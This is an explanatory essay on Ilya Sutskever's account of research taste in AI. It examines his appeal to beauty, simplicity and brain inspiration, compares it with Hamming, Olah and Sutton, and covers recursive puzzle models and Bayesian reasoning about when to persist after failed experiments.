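# Ilya Sutskever on research taste: beauty, simplicity and inspiration from the brain

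## What Sutskever said about research taste

Research taste is a researcher's judgment about which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. Scientists in many fields use the term. It has some practical importance in artificial intelligence now because AI systems carry out much of the other work of research. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of four leading AI laboratories that found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions, which suggests that people there still choose what to work on.

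Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-wrote several of the papers that present-day AI builds on. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, and he now runs Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). On 25 November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a long interview with him, which ended with Patel asking what research taste is. Sutskever's answer lasted a little over two minutes.

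### Neural networks and how they learn

Sutskever works on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A network is made of artificial neurons, small units of arithmetic loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where f is the function, the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. One neuron can do very little, but a network with enough of them can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog.

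Training a network means finding good weights, usually by backpropagation, the standard method. The network processes an example, and the training program measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The program then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with more examples.

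A language model is a neural network that learns from text. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large amount of writing. Nobody has to label this text, because the right answer is whatever comes next in it. Scaling means taking a recipe that already works, such as pre-training, and applying it with more data, more computing power and more parameters (the weights and constants). Sutskever says in the interview that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest, since they know they will get something for the money. They have no such assurance when they pay researchers to look for a new idea. Taste matters much more when progress depends on finding new ideas, and Sutskever thinks the field has now returned to that situation.

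### Sutskever's record

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel told Sutskever that people consider him to have the best taste in AI research in the world. As evidence, Patel said that Sutskever had co-authored the biggest things in the history of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), "from AlexNet to GPT-3". These were all team efforts, and Sutskever's part in them varied.

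AlexNet (2012), a network for recognising objects in photographs, was the work of Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and their supervisor at the University of Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton. It won that year's ImageNet competition by a margin that changed the direction of the field. Given five guesses per picture, it failed on 15.3% of the test images, while the runner-up failed on 26.2%. Krizhevsky was the first author and built the system. Hinton has said that Sutskever thought they should do it and Krizhevsky made it work. If that is right, Sutskever's contribution was almost entirely a matter of taste.

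Two years later, at Google, he was first author of the paper on sequence-to-sequence learning, written with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. One network converted an English sentence into a long list of numbers, and another produced a French translation from that list. Of the three lines of work, he has the clearest claim to have led this one. His role in the GPT series, OpenAI's language models, was more senior and less hands-on. The first GPT paper (2018) has four authors, with Alec Radford first and Sutskever last, the position usually given to a supervisor in machine-learning papers. He is one of 31 authors on the GPT-3 paper (2020). In a press release (2026) describing SSI, NVIDIA also credits him with contributing to AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go, and states that he "spearheaded" the research behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The release is promotional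 and gives no detail on what he did.

Such a list is limited evidence of one person's judgment. In *You and Your Research*, a talk about why so few scientists do significant work, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) said that people put great science down to luck, but that Einstein and Shannon each did several good things, which is more than luck explains. The argument has some force for Sutskever, who was close to the centre of the field's main advances several times over more than a decade. It is weaker because his successes were not independent of one another. AlexNet made him famous, and fame brought him to Google and OpenAI, where the colleagues and the computers were unusually good. Some of the later success would probably have come to anyone reasonably able in that position.

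Investors have bet heavily on Sutskever's taste, but outsiders can't yet judge it by his current work, only by his earlier work. He founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). The company's only goal is to safely develop AI systems smarter than humans, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. Gross left a year later and Sutskever became chief executive, writing that the technical team "continues to report to me" (SSI, 2025). In July 2026, after a look at what the announcement called "closely guarded research", NVIDIA invested in SSI and agreed to supply enough hardware to increase its computing power about tenfold. Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that the company had raised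 $7 billion by late August and that a product might be near.

### The closing exchange

Patel asked Sutskever both what research taste is and how he comes up with his ideas. Sutskever described what guides him, but didn't define taste or say how any particular idea came to him.

He began by saying that he could comment only for himself and that different people do it differently. This seems to be more than politeness, because he had said something similar four minutes earlier, when Patel asked what AI research would gain from many copies of him. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, since you want people who think differently. By that reasoning, a field in which everyone had his taste would probably be worse.

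Sutskever is guided by "an aesthetic of how AI should be", which he gets by thinking about how people are. He immediately added that it is very easy to do this incorrectly. He did not say how to tell the correct way from the incorrect one, but an earlier part of the interview suggests what he means. Patel had raised two common analogies for pre-training, childhood and biological evolution. Sutskever saw some similarity in both. But he said that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction as much data as a language model and knows much less, yet somehow knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. He had already said that he did not think pre-training had a human analogue. So thinking correctly about people includes rejecting poor comparisons, even flattering ones that suggest current training methods already resemble human learning.

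Sutskever suggested judging comparisons with the brain by asking whether the feature in question is fundamental, as neurons are and the brain's folds probably are not. His other examples of good borrowing were the distributed representation, in which a network encodes each thing as a pattern across many neurons, and the principle that a network should learn from experience because the brain does.

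All three ideas were well established before Sutskever entered the field. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron in 1943. The ideas illustrate what he means fairly well, but everyone already knows that they worked. They don't show him using his taste to judge an idea whose success was still uncertain, which is what Patel wanted to hear about. He was no more forthcoming about SSI. Asked earlier what the company would do differently, he said he wanted to investigate some ideas he thought were promising and "see if they are indeed promising or not".

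Sutskever then said that an idea should have "beauty, simplicity, elegance, correct inspiration from the brain", with no room for ugliness and all of these qualities present at the same time. He added that the more they are present, the more confident you can be. Strictly, these are different rules, because the first excludes any idea that lacks one of the qualities, while the second is a matter of degree. They are compatible if he means that every quality has to be present to some degree and that confidence grows with the degree, which seems the natural reading.

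A harder problem is that three of the four items on the list, beauty, simplicity and elegance, are close in meaning. Most people who call a theory elegant mean that it is simple and pleasing. By the end of the answer, Sutskever himself had shortened the list to "multifaceted beauty and inspiration by the brain". A second sign adds evidence only if it can be absent when the first is present. Suppose that one in ten ideas of a certain kind works out, and that a given sign is three times as common among the ideas that work as among those that don't. An idea with that sign has a 25% chance of working. An idea with two such signs, each independent of the other, has a 50% chance. But if the second sign always accompanies the first, the chance stays at 25%. Beauty, simplicity and elegance look more like one sign counted three times. An idea can plausibly be beautiful without resembling the brain,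 though, so having both of those qualities may be stronger evidence than having one.

Sutskever calls the confidence that comes out of all this "top-down belief", a conviction, held on general grounds, that something like the idea has to work. It sustains the researcher when experiments go the wrong way. A correct idea can fail because of a bug in the code, and a researcher who sees only the bad result can't tell whether to keep debugging or give up on the direction, so they rely on top-down belief to decide.

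A researcher finds a candidate idea by thinking about people, then strips it down by asking what is fundamental. The idea's beauty and its likeness to the brain determine how strongly to believe in it, and the strength of that belief determines how many failures the researcher will tolerate. An early error therefore carries through to the end. Someone who has mistaken an incidental feature of the brain for a fundamental one will keep debugging as confidently as someone who chose well.

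Sutskever left much undefined, especially beauty. He did not say what makes an idea about neural networks beautiful, or whether two good researchers would agree on it. He came closest to giving a reason for preferring simplicity while discussing human emotions, when he said that complex things can be very useful but simple things are useful across a very broad range of situations. He also did not say how much contrary evidence should outweigh a top-down belief. These gaps are understandable, because he was answering the last question of a long conversation and describing his own habits, which he did not claim were a method for others.

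### Other accounts of taste

John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, also prefers simple ideas, but for a different reason. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, he tells young researchers to watch what happens to ideas after publication. Some become building blocks for later work, while others are forgotten because they are too complicated or fragile, or because they improve results too little. On this view, the preference for simplicity is based on which ideas have lasted, and anyone can check it against the literature. Sutskever's aesthetic may have formed in much the same way, over years of seeing what worked, but he presented it as coming from reflection on people and the brain.

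Hamming was concerned with choosing problems, and Sutskever mostly with judging ideas for a solution. At Bell Labs, Hamming used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems of their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. He thought a problem's importance depended on having "a reasonable attack" as well as on its consequences. Time travel and antigravity would have enormous consequences, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody had such an attack. He thought great scientists keep in mind ten to twenty important problems that they don't yet know how to attack, and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one. Sutskever doesn't mention importance or whether the time is ripe in his answer, perhaps because he takes the importance of his own problem for granted. Hamming does mention elegance in his talk, but gives it a smaller role. He once replaced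 a working but "crummy" method for a calculation with an elegant one that gave the same answers, so that his report would convince sceptics.

Hamming and Sutskever are closer on conviction. Hamming admired courage and thought emotional commitment was necessary for first-class work. But he paired belief with doubt, which Sutskever does not do in his answer. Hamming said great scientists "believe the theory enough to go ahead" and doubt it enough to notice its faults. He cited Darwin, who wrote down every piece of evidence against his views because he otherwise forgot it. A researcher with a strong top-down belief could easily adopt this habit.

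In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems, and treats it as a skill that is hard to develop because feedback is scarce. Testing a research idea properly often takes months, so a researcher learns only a few times a year whether a choice was good. Olah therefore suggests ways to get much more feedback, though of lower quality. A student can list ideas, have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and then discuss the disagreements. When someone else publishes an idea the student once had, the student can compare the result with what they expected. Sutskever didn't say how he developed his taste or how others might, so the two accounts don't really conflict on this point.

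Sutskever's and Olah's views are in tension over persistence. Olah lists getting too attached to one direction first among the ways taste can fail, and he advises researchers to spend a week or two every year or two asking what they would work on if they were starting from scratch. A researcher sustained by a top-down belief and one who continues because of the work already put in may behave identically for months. Olah also reprints a comment from the researcher Christian Szegedy, who found in hindsight that most of his mistakes came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everybody had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, because people who ignored everyone and turned out to be wrong are seldom asked for advice. The warning also applies to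 Sutskever, whose answer mentions no idea that struck him as beautiful and then failed, so it doesn't show how often that feeling misleads him.

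## How simplicity and the brain are used to select ideas

Sutskever's criteria are useful only if a researcher can apply them before knowing whether an idea works. His examples in 2025 don't show this, but he gave a better one in *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, when he recalled how he came to believe, in about 2010, that a large neural network could recognise objects. People recognise an object in roughly a tenth of a second. Neurons fire perhaps ten times in that period, so the brain must do the job in about ten consecutive steps. Sutskever reasoned that ten layers should therefore be enough for a neural network, and James Martens had just trained one that deep from scratch. In 2012, AlexNet recognised objects with eight layers.

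Sutskever's argument takes very little from the brain. He reasoned that human vision proves a short computation can solve the problem, so a network of similar depth is worth building. The argument also requires an artificial neuron to do about as much in one step as a real one, which he said he assumed. He gave this account long after AlexNet had succeeded and may remember his reasoning as neater than it was, but the argument relies only on what he could have known at the time.

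### Neurons, folds and representations

Sutskever also told Fridman that analogies between networks and the brain have to be precise, and that very few had succeeded. He gave the artificial neuron and the convolutional network as examples of success. Each neuron in a convolutional network responds to only a small patch of an image, as neurons in the early visual system do.

Sutskever told Patel that his reason for copying the brain's neurons but not its folds was that the brain has many neurons and copying them feels right. Number can't be the only test, because the brain has about as many glial cells, which support the neurons, and few AI researchers copy those. The brain also produces enormous numbers of spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to communicate, but in 2020 Sutskever doubted that spikes were important. He said that people who got spiking networks to work did it by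 making them simulate ordinary neural networks.

It seems better to choose which features of the brain to copy by asking what each one is for. Biologists usually explain the brain's folds as a way to fit a large sheet of cortex into a small skull. An artificial network doesn't have to fit in a skull, so it doesn't need folds, but neurons carry out the computation itself. Sutskever didn't put it this way, but asking this question leads to the same conclusions he reached.

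Distributed representation hardly needs support from biology, which makes it safer to rely on than an idea supported only by its resemblance to the brain. A network with three neurons, each either on or off, can represent three things if each neuron stands for one thing. If each thing is instead a pattern across all three neurons, the network can represent eight, and every extra neuron doubles the number. Patterns can also share neurons. If the neurons mean "alive", "flies" and "large", a sparrow is on-on-off and an airliner is off-on-on, so whatever the network learns about sparrows through the "flies" neuron carries over to airliners. Neurons in real networks rarely have such tidy meanings.

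The principle that AI should learn from experience doesn't help much in choosing between ideas, because almost every method in machine learning learns from data. It rules out more if it means learning throughout life, since that excludes training a model once and then fixing its weights. Sutskever told Patel that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead, and he pictured a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who goes out and learns a job.

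### The local learning rule

In his remaining example, Sutskever said that "you want some local learning rule" to change the connections between neurons, because it seems plausible that the brain has one. Of his examples, this one fits the history of the field worst.

In shorter notation, a neuron's output is y = f(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of its inputs. A local rule changes a connection using only information available at the two neurons it joins. The best-known local rule comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together:

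Δwᵢ = η xᵢ y

Here Δwᵢ is the change in the weight on input i, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For a neuron in a middle layer, backpropagation instead uses

Δwᵢ = −η xᵢ δ, where δ = f′(w·x + b) × (v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + …)

Here, f′ is the slope of the function f. Each v is the weight from this neuron to a neuron in the next layer, and each numbered δ is that next neuron's error signal, which depends on errors and weights in later layers.

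A neuron has input 1, output 0.5 and slope 1, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Hebb's rule raises the input weight by 0.05 whether the network's answer was right or wrong. If the neuron feeds two others through weights of 2 and −1, and their error signals are 0.3 and 0.1, backpropagation gives δ = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and lowers the input weight by 0.05. If the first error signal were −0.3 instead, δ would be −0.7 and the input weight would rise by 0.07, even though nothing at that connection had changed.

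Backpropagation, the method that made neural networks successful, is not local in the sense Sutskever finds plausible. He certainly knows this. In 2020 he told Fridman that he was a big fan of backpropagation because it solves the fundamental problem of finding a neural circuit that meets given constraints. He also thought it would be nice if some people used simulations to study a local rule from neuroscience. Under that rule, a connection strengthens if its signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if it arrives just after. Perhaps in 2025 he meant only that learning should consist of changing connections, which backpropagation does, but then the word "local" would be redundant.

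*Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), by Timothy Lillicrap, Adam Santoro, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, offers a more interesting defence. The cortex has many connections running backwards, from later areas to earlier ones. The paper suggests that these connections nudge the earlier neurons towards activity that would have produced a better result. If a neuron's activity is y before the nudge and ŷ after it, the difference ŷ − y can serve as its error signal, and the rule becomes Δwᵢ = η xᵢ (ŷ − y). Everything in that formula is available at the connection. The backward connections don't have to match the forward weights exactly, since Lillicrap had shown earlier that some networks can learn when the backward connections are fixed and random.

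Nobody has shown that the brain learns this way. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, again including Lillicrap and Hinton, tested several biologically motivated methods and found that they did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. If the brain does learn this way, it shares with AlexNet a way of working out how much each connection contributed to an error, and locality would be a constraint specific to biology.

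### Telling the fundamental from the incidental

Correct inspiration from the brain helps to select ideas only if the researcher first chooses the level of description at which to compare a method with the brain. Otherwise, once the result is known, someone can always find a level at which a successful method resembles the brain or a failed one differs from it. A defender of Sutskever could do this by saying that assigning credit for errors was the fundamental feature all along.

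Sutskever has one argument that can be applied before an idea is tested. He told Patel that when people are good at something their ancestors needed for millions of years, such as vision or movement, evolution may have built in a specialised solution. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so if people still learn them quickly and reliably, the brain probably has some better general way of learning. This is a good reason to think there is something fundamental to find, but it doesn't identify which feature of the brain is responsible. Sutskever declined to discuss his own ideas about which feature it might be.

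Sutskever's remarks on emotion show how much work remains after someone notices an interesting feature of the brain. He described a man who lost his emotional processing to brain damage. He remained articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever tentatively suggested that emotions act as part of a value function. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, a value function estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but a system without a value function gets no such signal until the game ends. With a value function, a system working on a proof could abandon a bad line of reasoning after a thousand steps and learn to avoid it next time.

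The comparison between emotions and value functions is plausible, but one clinical story is weak evidence for it. AI researchers had value functions decades before this conversation, so the comparison uses a known technique to help explain the brain and has not yet produced a new one. Sutskever said that anything you can do with a value function you can do without one, only more slowly. He said the most fundamental thing is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. By that standard, emotions are probably useful to copy but not fundamental.

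### Three meanings of simplicity

Simplicity is somewhat easier to define precisely, although the word covers several properties. An idea may be simple because it has few parts, has a short description, or works in many settings.

Sutskever's comments on emotion link the first property to the third. He said that because emotions are not very sophisticated, they serve people well in a world very unlike the one they evolved in. He admitted that hunger is an exception, since it guides people badly when food is abundant. In 2020 he made a similar point about machine learning, saying that it has only one, two or three very simple principles, which apply in almost the same way to images, language and action. Of the possible reasons for wanting simplicity, his remarks most strongly support breadth of use. But simplicity can't be defined as breadth of use, because then even a complicated idea would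 count as simple if it were widely useful.

Sutskever also said in 2020 that if you could find the shortest program that outputs your data, you could use it to make the best possible predictions. No computer can find that program in general, and he thought neural networks were the next best thing. He described a trained network as a large circuit whose weights contain only a small amount of information. By this measure, a model with billions of parameters can be simpler than a much smaller program full of special cases.

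The transformer, the network design behind GPT and most later language models, shows why these distinctions are needed. Sutskever called it the most important advance in network architecture in recent history. He said that it succeeded by combining several ideas, and that removing any one would make it much less successful. It uses attention, which calculates how relevant the parts of the input are to each other. It also runs very fast on graphics processors, and it is easier to train because it is not recurrent, meaning that it does not keep feeding a running state back into itself. It is therefore less simple than a design built on one idea. It also owes little to the brain, which is full of recurrent connections, so someone who insisted on likeness to the brain in 2017 might well have rejected it. But it is very widely useful. Sutskever pointed out that language researchers once had a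 separate design for every small problem and now used the transformer for all of them.

### Beauty in physics

Sutskever values simplicity partly because it is beautiful, and physicists have longer experience of choosing ideas for their beauty. In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that this practice had led her field astray. Her main example was supersymmetry, a theory in which every known kind of particle has a partner that nobody has yet seen. The theory appealed to physicists partly because it explained why the Higgs boson is so light. Quantum effects ought to make the Higgs enormously heavier unless several unrelated numbers happen to cancel almost perfectly. The partners would produce this cancellation automatically, provided they were not too heavy themselves. Many physicists thought this explanation was too elegant to be wrong and expected the Large Hadron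 Collider to find the partners. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, but it had found no partners when Hossenfelder wrote her book.

Hossenfelder argues that scientists get their sense of beauty from theories that worked before, and that the next theory need not resemble them. Johannes Kepler once proposed a beautiful but wrong model that fitted the orbits of the planets inside nested regular solids. When data are scarce, researchers can keep adjusting a beautiful theory for decades.

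The best reply is that physicists had to rely on beauty for so long because particle colliders take decades to build, whereas an AI researcher can often try a small version of an idea within days. Choosing what to test by its beauty does little harm if the test follows soon. Frequent results should also improve researchers' sense of beauty, since people come to admire the kinds of ideas that keep working. The philosopher James McAllister has described scientific taste as forming in roughly this way. The reply is weaker for ideas that can be tested properly only at great expense, or whose supporters explain away every bad result.

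In the interview with Patel, Sutskever let evidence overrule an idea he liked, though the idea was a theory about the brain and not a design for an AI system. He was wondering how evolution could make people care about something as abstract as social standing, and suggested that the genome might specify a location in the brain and make people value whatever activity happens there. He said this "would have been cool if it was true," but rejected it because some people who had half of their brain removed in childhood still have all the usual brain regions, which have moved into the remaining half.

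### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave a different argument for simple methods in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Looking back over seventy years of AI, he saw that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first and was satisfying, but general methods that could use much more computing power later overtook those programs. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

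Sutton's essay supports Sutskever on simplicity, but for a reason Sutskever didn't mention. A method with few built-in assumptions leaves the system free to find whatever complicated structure the problem has, and computing power keeps getting cheaper. The essay gives much less support to the habit of thinking about how people are, because Sutton thought that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that building in "how we think we think" does not work in the long run.

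The two views are compatible if researchers copy how people learn but not what they know. Artificial neurons and learning from experience pass this test. A learned value function, a central tool of Sutton's field, also passes, but a set of emotions copied by hand from human psychology would not. Convolution is a borderline case. Its built-in assumption about images helped greatly in 2012, but transformers without it have since matched convolutional networks when trained on enough data.

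### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In 2025, researchers happened to test simplicity and brain inspiration against each other. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a small network for solving puzzles, HRM, based on three features of the brain. Brain areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and feedback connections let the brain refine an answer repeatedly. So HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast module for details, which updates twice for each update of the slow one. The model runs this whole process up to 16 times, feeding its result back in each time.

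Wang and colleagues also avoided full backpropagation. They sent the error signal back through only the last update of each module and treated everything earlier as fixed. This saves memory, and they considered it more biologically plausible because the brain could perhaps do it with local learning rules.

HRM, which has only 27 million parameters, tiny by current standards, solved 40.3% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, solved 34.5%. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

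In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested which parts of HRM accounted for its performance. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for its size. But when the testers replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five points of HRM's, even though HRM used more computing power. Repeated refinement made a much bigger difference. Allowing one round of it during training added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Much of the rest came from training on the example pairs of the test puzzles. A model trained only on those pairs still reached 31% on the public set, compared with 41% for the full version, which also trained on 560 other puzzles.

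Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and dropped the biological rationale altogether. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network of two layers where HRM has two networks of four. It keeps two running states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau describes them simply as the current answer and the reasoning behind it. TRM has 7 million parameters and beat HRM on every benchmark that both models attempted. It won first prize for papers in that year's ARC competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). (Both parameter counts leave out a table of about 449 million further numbers, which the models use to identify individual puzzles, as Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, point out.)

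Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM on very hard Sudokus with HRM's shortened error signal, the part of HRM closest to Sutskever's local learning rule, and it scored 56.5%. With backpropagation through a full cycle of updates instead, it scored 87.4%, the largest gain from any single change in that set of tests. The shortened signal is mathematically sound only if the network's state has settled before the last update, and Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that after four updates it had not.

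Simplifying didn't always help, however. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged TRM's two states into one, the Sudoku score fell to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) avoided this problem in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* with STRM, a model that has a single state. Some parts of the state change quickly and others slowly, and the model reads the answer only from the slow parts.

| Model | Networks | States | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) | Sudoku-Extreme |
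|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| TRM | 1 | 2 | 44.6% | 7.8% | 87.4% |
| STRM | 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 92.1% |

These scores are for very small models. A system built on the large language model Grok 4 had already reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 when Jolicoeur-Martineau published.

Other work from 2026 mostly agrees that the hierarchy is unnecessary. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that networks that refine an answer repeatedly beat those that don't, but that a single-state version completed Sudokus slightly better than HRM. In HRM, the slow module held the developing solution in Sudoku, while the fast module held most of the intermediate path in mazes. This doesn't fit the account of a planner directing a worker very well. Neri and colleagues added another level of nesting to HRM, TRM and a related model and saw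 no consistent benefit. However, they trained with so little computing power that every version solved almost no puzzles, so they left the question open.

The brain was still a useful guide here. Repeated refinement, one of Wang and colleagues' three principles, accounts for much of HRM's success. Different speeds may matter as well. When Glass and colleagues made every part of STRM's state change at the same rate, its final Sudoku score fell from 91.2% to 81.9%. But the biological arguments for the separate modules and the shortened error signal were just as plausible, and researchers needed experiments to find out which features were worth keeping.

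## When to keep going after an experiment fails

Sutskever argues for top-down belief because a bad result may come from a bug rather than a wrong idea. Bugs are easy to miss in machine learning because a network with a bug usually still runs and often still learns something. The learning rate may be too high, the weights may start at bad values, or the program may pair some pictures with the wrong labels, but in each case the researcher sees only a disappointing score.

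Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the physicist doesn't learn which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge, adding that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs.

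The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it had to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was slightly off too, so astronomers supposed that another planet, Vulcan, was orbiting close to the sun. Vulcan doesn't exist, and this time the fault lay in Newton's theory, which Einstein's general relativity replaced. Duhem hoped scientists' "good sense" would tell them when to give up a hypothesis. Top-down belief plays much the same role in Sutskever's account. It also has much the same weakness, since sensible people looked for both planets and couldn't tell beforehand which search would fail.

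AI researchers have an easier time than the astronomers did. They can read their code, run it on a small problem whose answer they already know, or replace one part at a time. But they can rarely check everything, and failing to find a bug doesn't prove there isn't one.

### How much a failure should count

Some invented numbers help to show what a prior belief can and can't do. Suppose that a right idea fails a given run half the time, because of bugs and bad settings, and that a wrong idea fails 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence,

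odds after = odds before × (chance of failure if right ÷ chance of failure if wrong)

A belief of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. After three independent failures, the odds are about 1.3 to 1, which is a belief of 0.57.

| Belief at the start | After one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

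Two researchers can therefore see the same three failures and reasonably do different things, because the first still thinks the idea is more likely right than wrong, while the second thinks it is probably wrong. Sutskever is correct that the data don't settle the matter without a prior belief. But even a strong belief weakens quickly, and three failures have taken the first researcher from near certainty to only slightly better than even odds.

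Suppose that careful checking reduces a right idea's failure rate from 50% to 10%, while wrong ideas fail as often as before. A single failure then lowers a belief of 0.9 to about 0.49. One failure after careful checking is as much evidence against the idea as about three and a half failures without it. Debugging therefore gives a good idea another chance and also makes the next failure much stronger evidence against the idea. A researcher who believes strongly in an idea and debugs thoroughly should find out sooner if it is wrong.

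The calculation for three failures works only if they are independent. If the researcher reruns the same code with the same bug, it is certain to fail again, so ten such failures are only as much evidence as one. If the researcher later finds a bug that would have ruined the run however good the idea was, that failure drops out of the calculation and the belief returns to its earlier value.

A success is stronger evidence than a failure here. A right idea succeeds in half of its unchecked runs and a wrong one in only 5%, so one success multiplies the odds that the idea is right by ten and would raise the first researcher's confidence from 0.57 back to 0.93. This is a fairly good argument for persistence in a field where experiments often fail for irrelevant reasons. It depends on the researcher also checking successes for bugs, which people are less inclined to do.

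### Deep networks that seemed impossible to train

Sutskever's own work includes a good example of a setup that made an idea look worse than it was. For years, most researchers believed that the standard training method could not train deep networks from random starting weights, or recurrent networks, which in effect have a layer for every time step. In 2010 James Martens trained deep networks with a much more complicated method, which uses how the slope of the error changes as well as the slope itself. *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (Sutskever, Martens and colleagues, 2013) then showed that the standard method had been nearly good enough, but needed well-chosen random starting weights and a well-tuned form of momentum.

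Momentum keeps part of the previous change to each weight and adds the new one to it:

new step = μ × previous step − η × slope

Here η is again the learning rate, and μ is a number between 0 and 1. When μ is 0, this is ordinary training. When μ is 0.99 and the slope stays the same, the steps gradually grow to a hundred times their original size, so training moves much faster along a long, gentle descent.

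Sutskever and his co-authors tested this on networks of 7 to 11 layers that had to reproduce an image after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. All began from good starting weights. Adding momentum, at its best settings, reduced the training error from 0.48 to 0.074 on pictures of curves, from 2.1 to 0.73 on handwritten digits, and from 36.4 to 7.7 on faces. These results beat those Martens published in 2010, though an improved version of the complicated method still did slightly better. Networks with poor starting weights still trained badly with momentum. Sutskever and his colleagues concluded that earlier attempts had "likely failed due to poor initialization schemes".

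Researchers had neglected momentum partly because theoretical analyses in the 1990s focused on the last phase of training, when the weights are already close to their final values and momentum gives no lasting advantage. In deep networks, the long early phase matters more. So the mistake was partly in the code and partly in researchers' assumptions about training, and a search for bugs would not have uncovered those assumptions.

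The example supports Sutskever's claim that people can give up on a correct idea because of a bad setup, but it is weaker evidence for top-down belief. Other groups had already trained networks of up to eleven layers from good random starts, as noted in the paper, and AlexNet had won its competition the year before. Sutskever recalled in 2020 that his own conviction about deep networks came after Martens's success. An experiment that varied the starting weights and the momentum separately settled the question in 2013. Conviction may well have motivated the experiment, but someone with only a moderate belief could have run it too.

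### Persistence that makes progress

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to distinguish reasonable persistence from stubbornness. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of other assumptions around it. When a prediction fails, they keep the core and change something in the belt, which Lakatos thought was often the right thing to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he called a programme progressive if its changes lead to new and surprising predictions and some of these come true. One of his examples was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict a comet's return, which happened about when Halley had said it would. A programme is degenerating if it makes no new predictions, or if its new predictions keep failing and its supporters only explain the failures afterwards.

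In Lakatos's terms, top-down belief protects the hard core, and debugging changes the protective belt of assumptions around it. How researchers respond to each failure therefore matters more than how many failures they have had. A good response draws a prediction from the diagnosis and tests it, as the 2013 paper did. If bad starting weights were to blame, better ones should make deep networks trainable by a simple method, and they did. A researcher who blames the random seed one week and the dataset the next, without predicting anything from either diagnosis, is doing badly even if the idea eventually turns out to be right.

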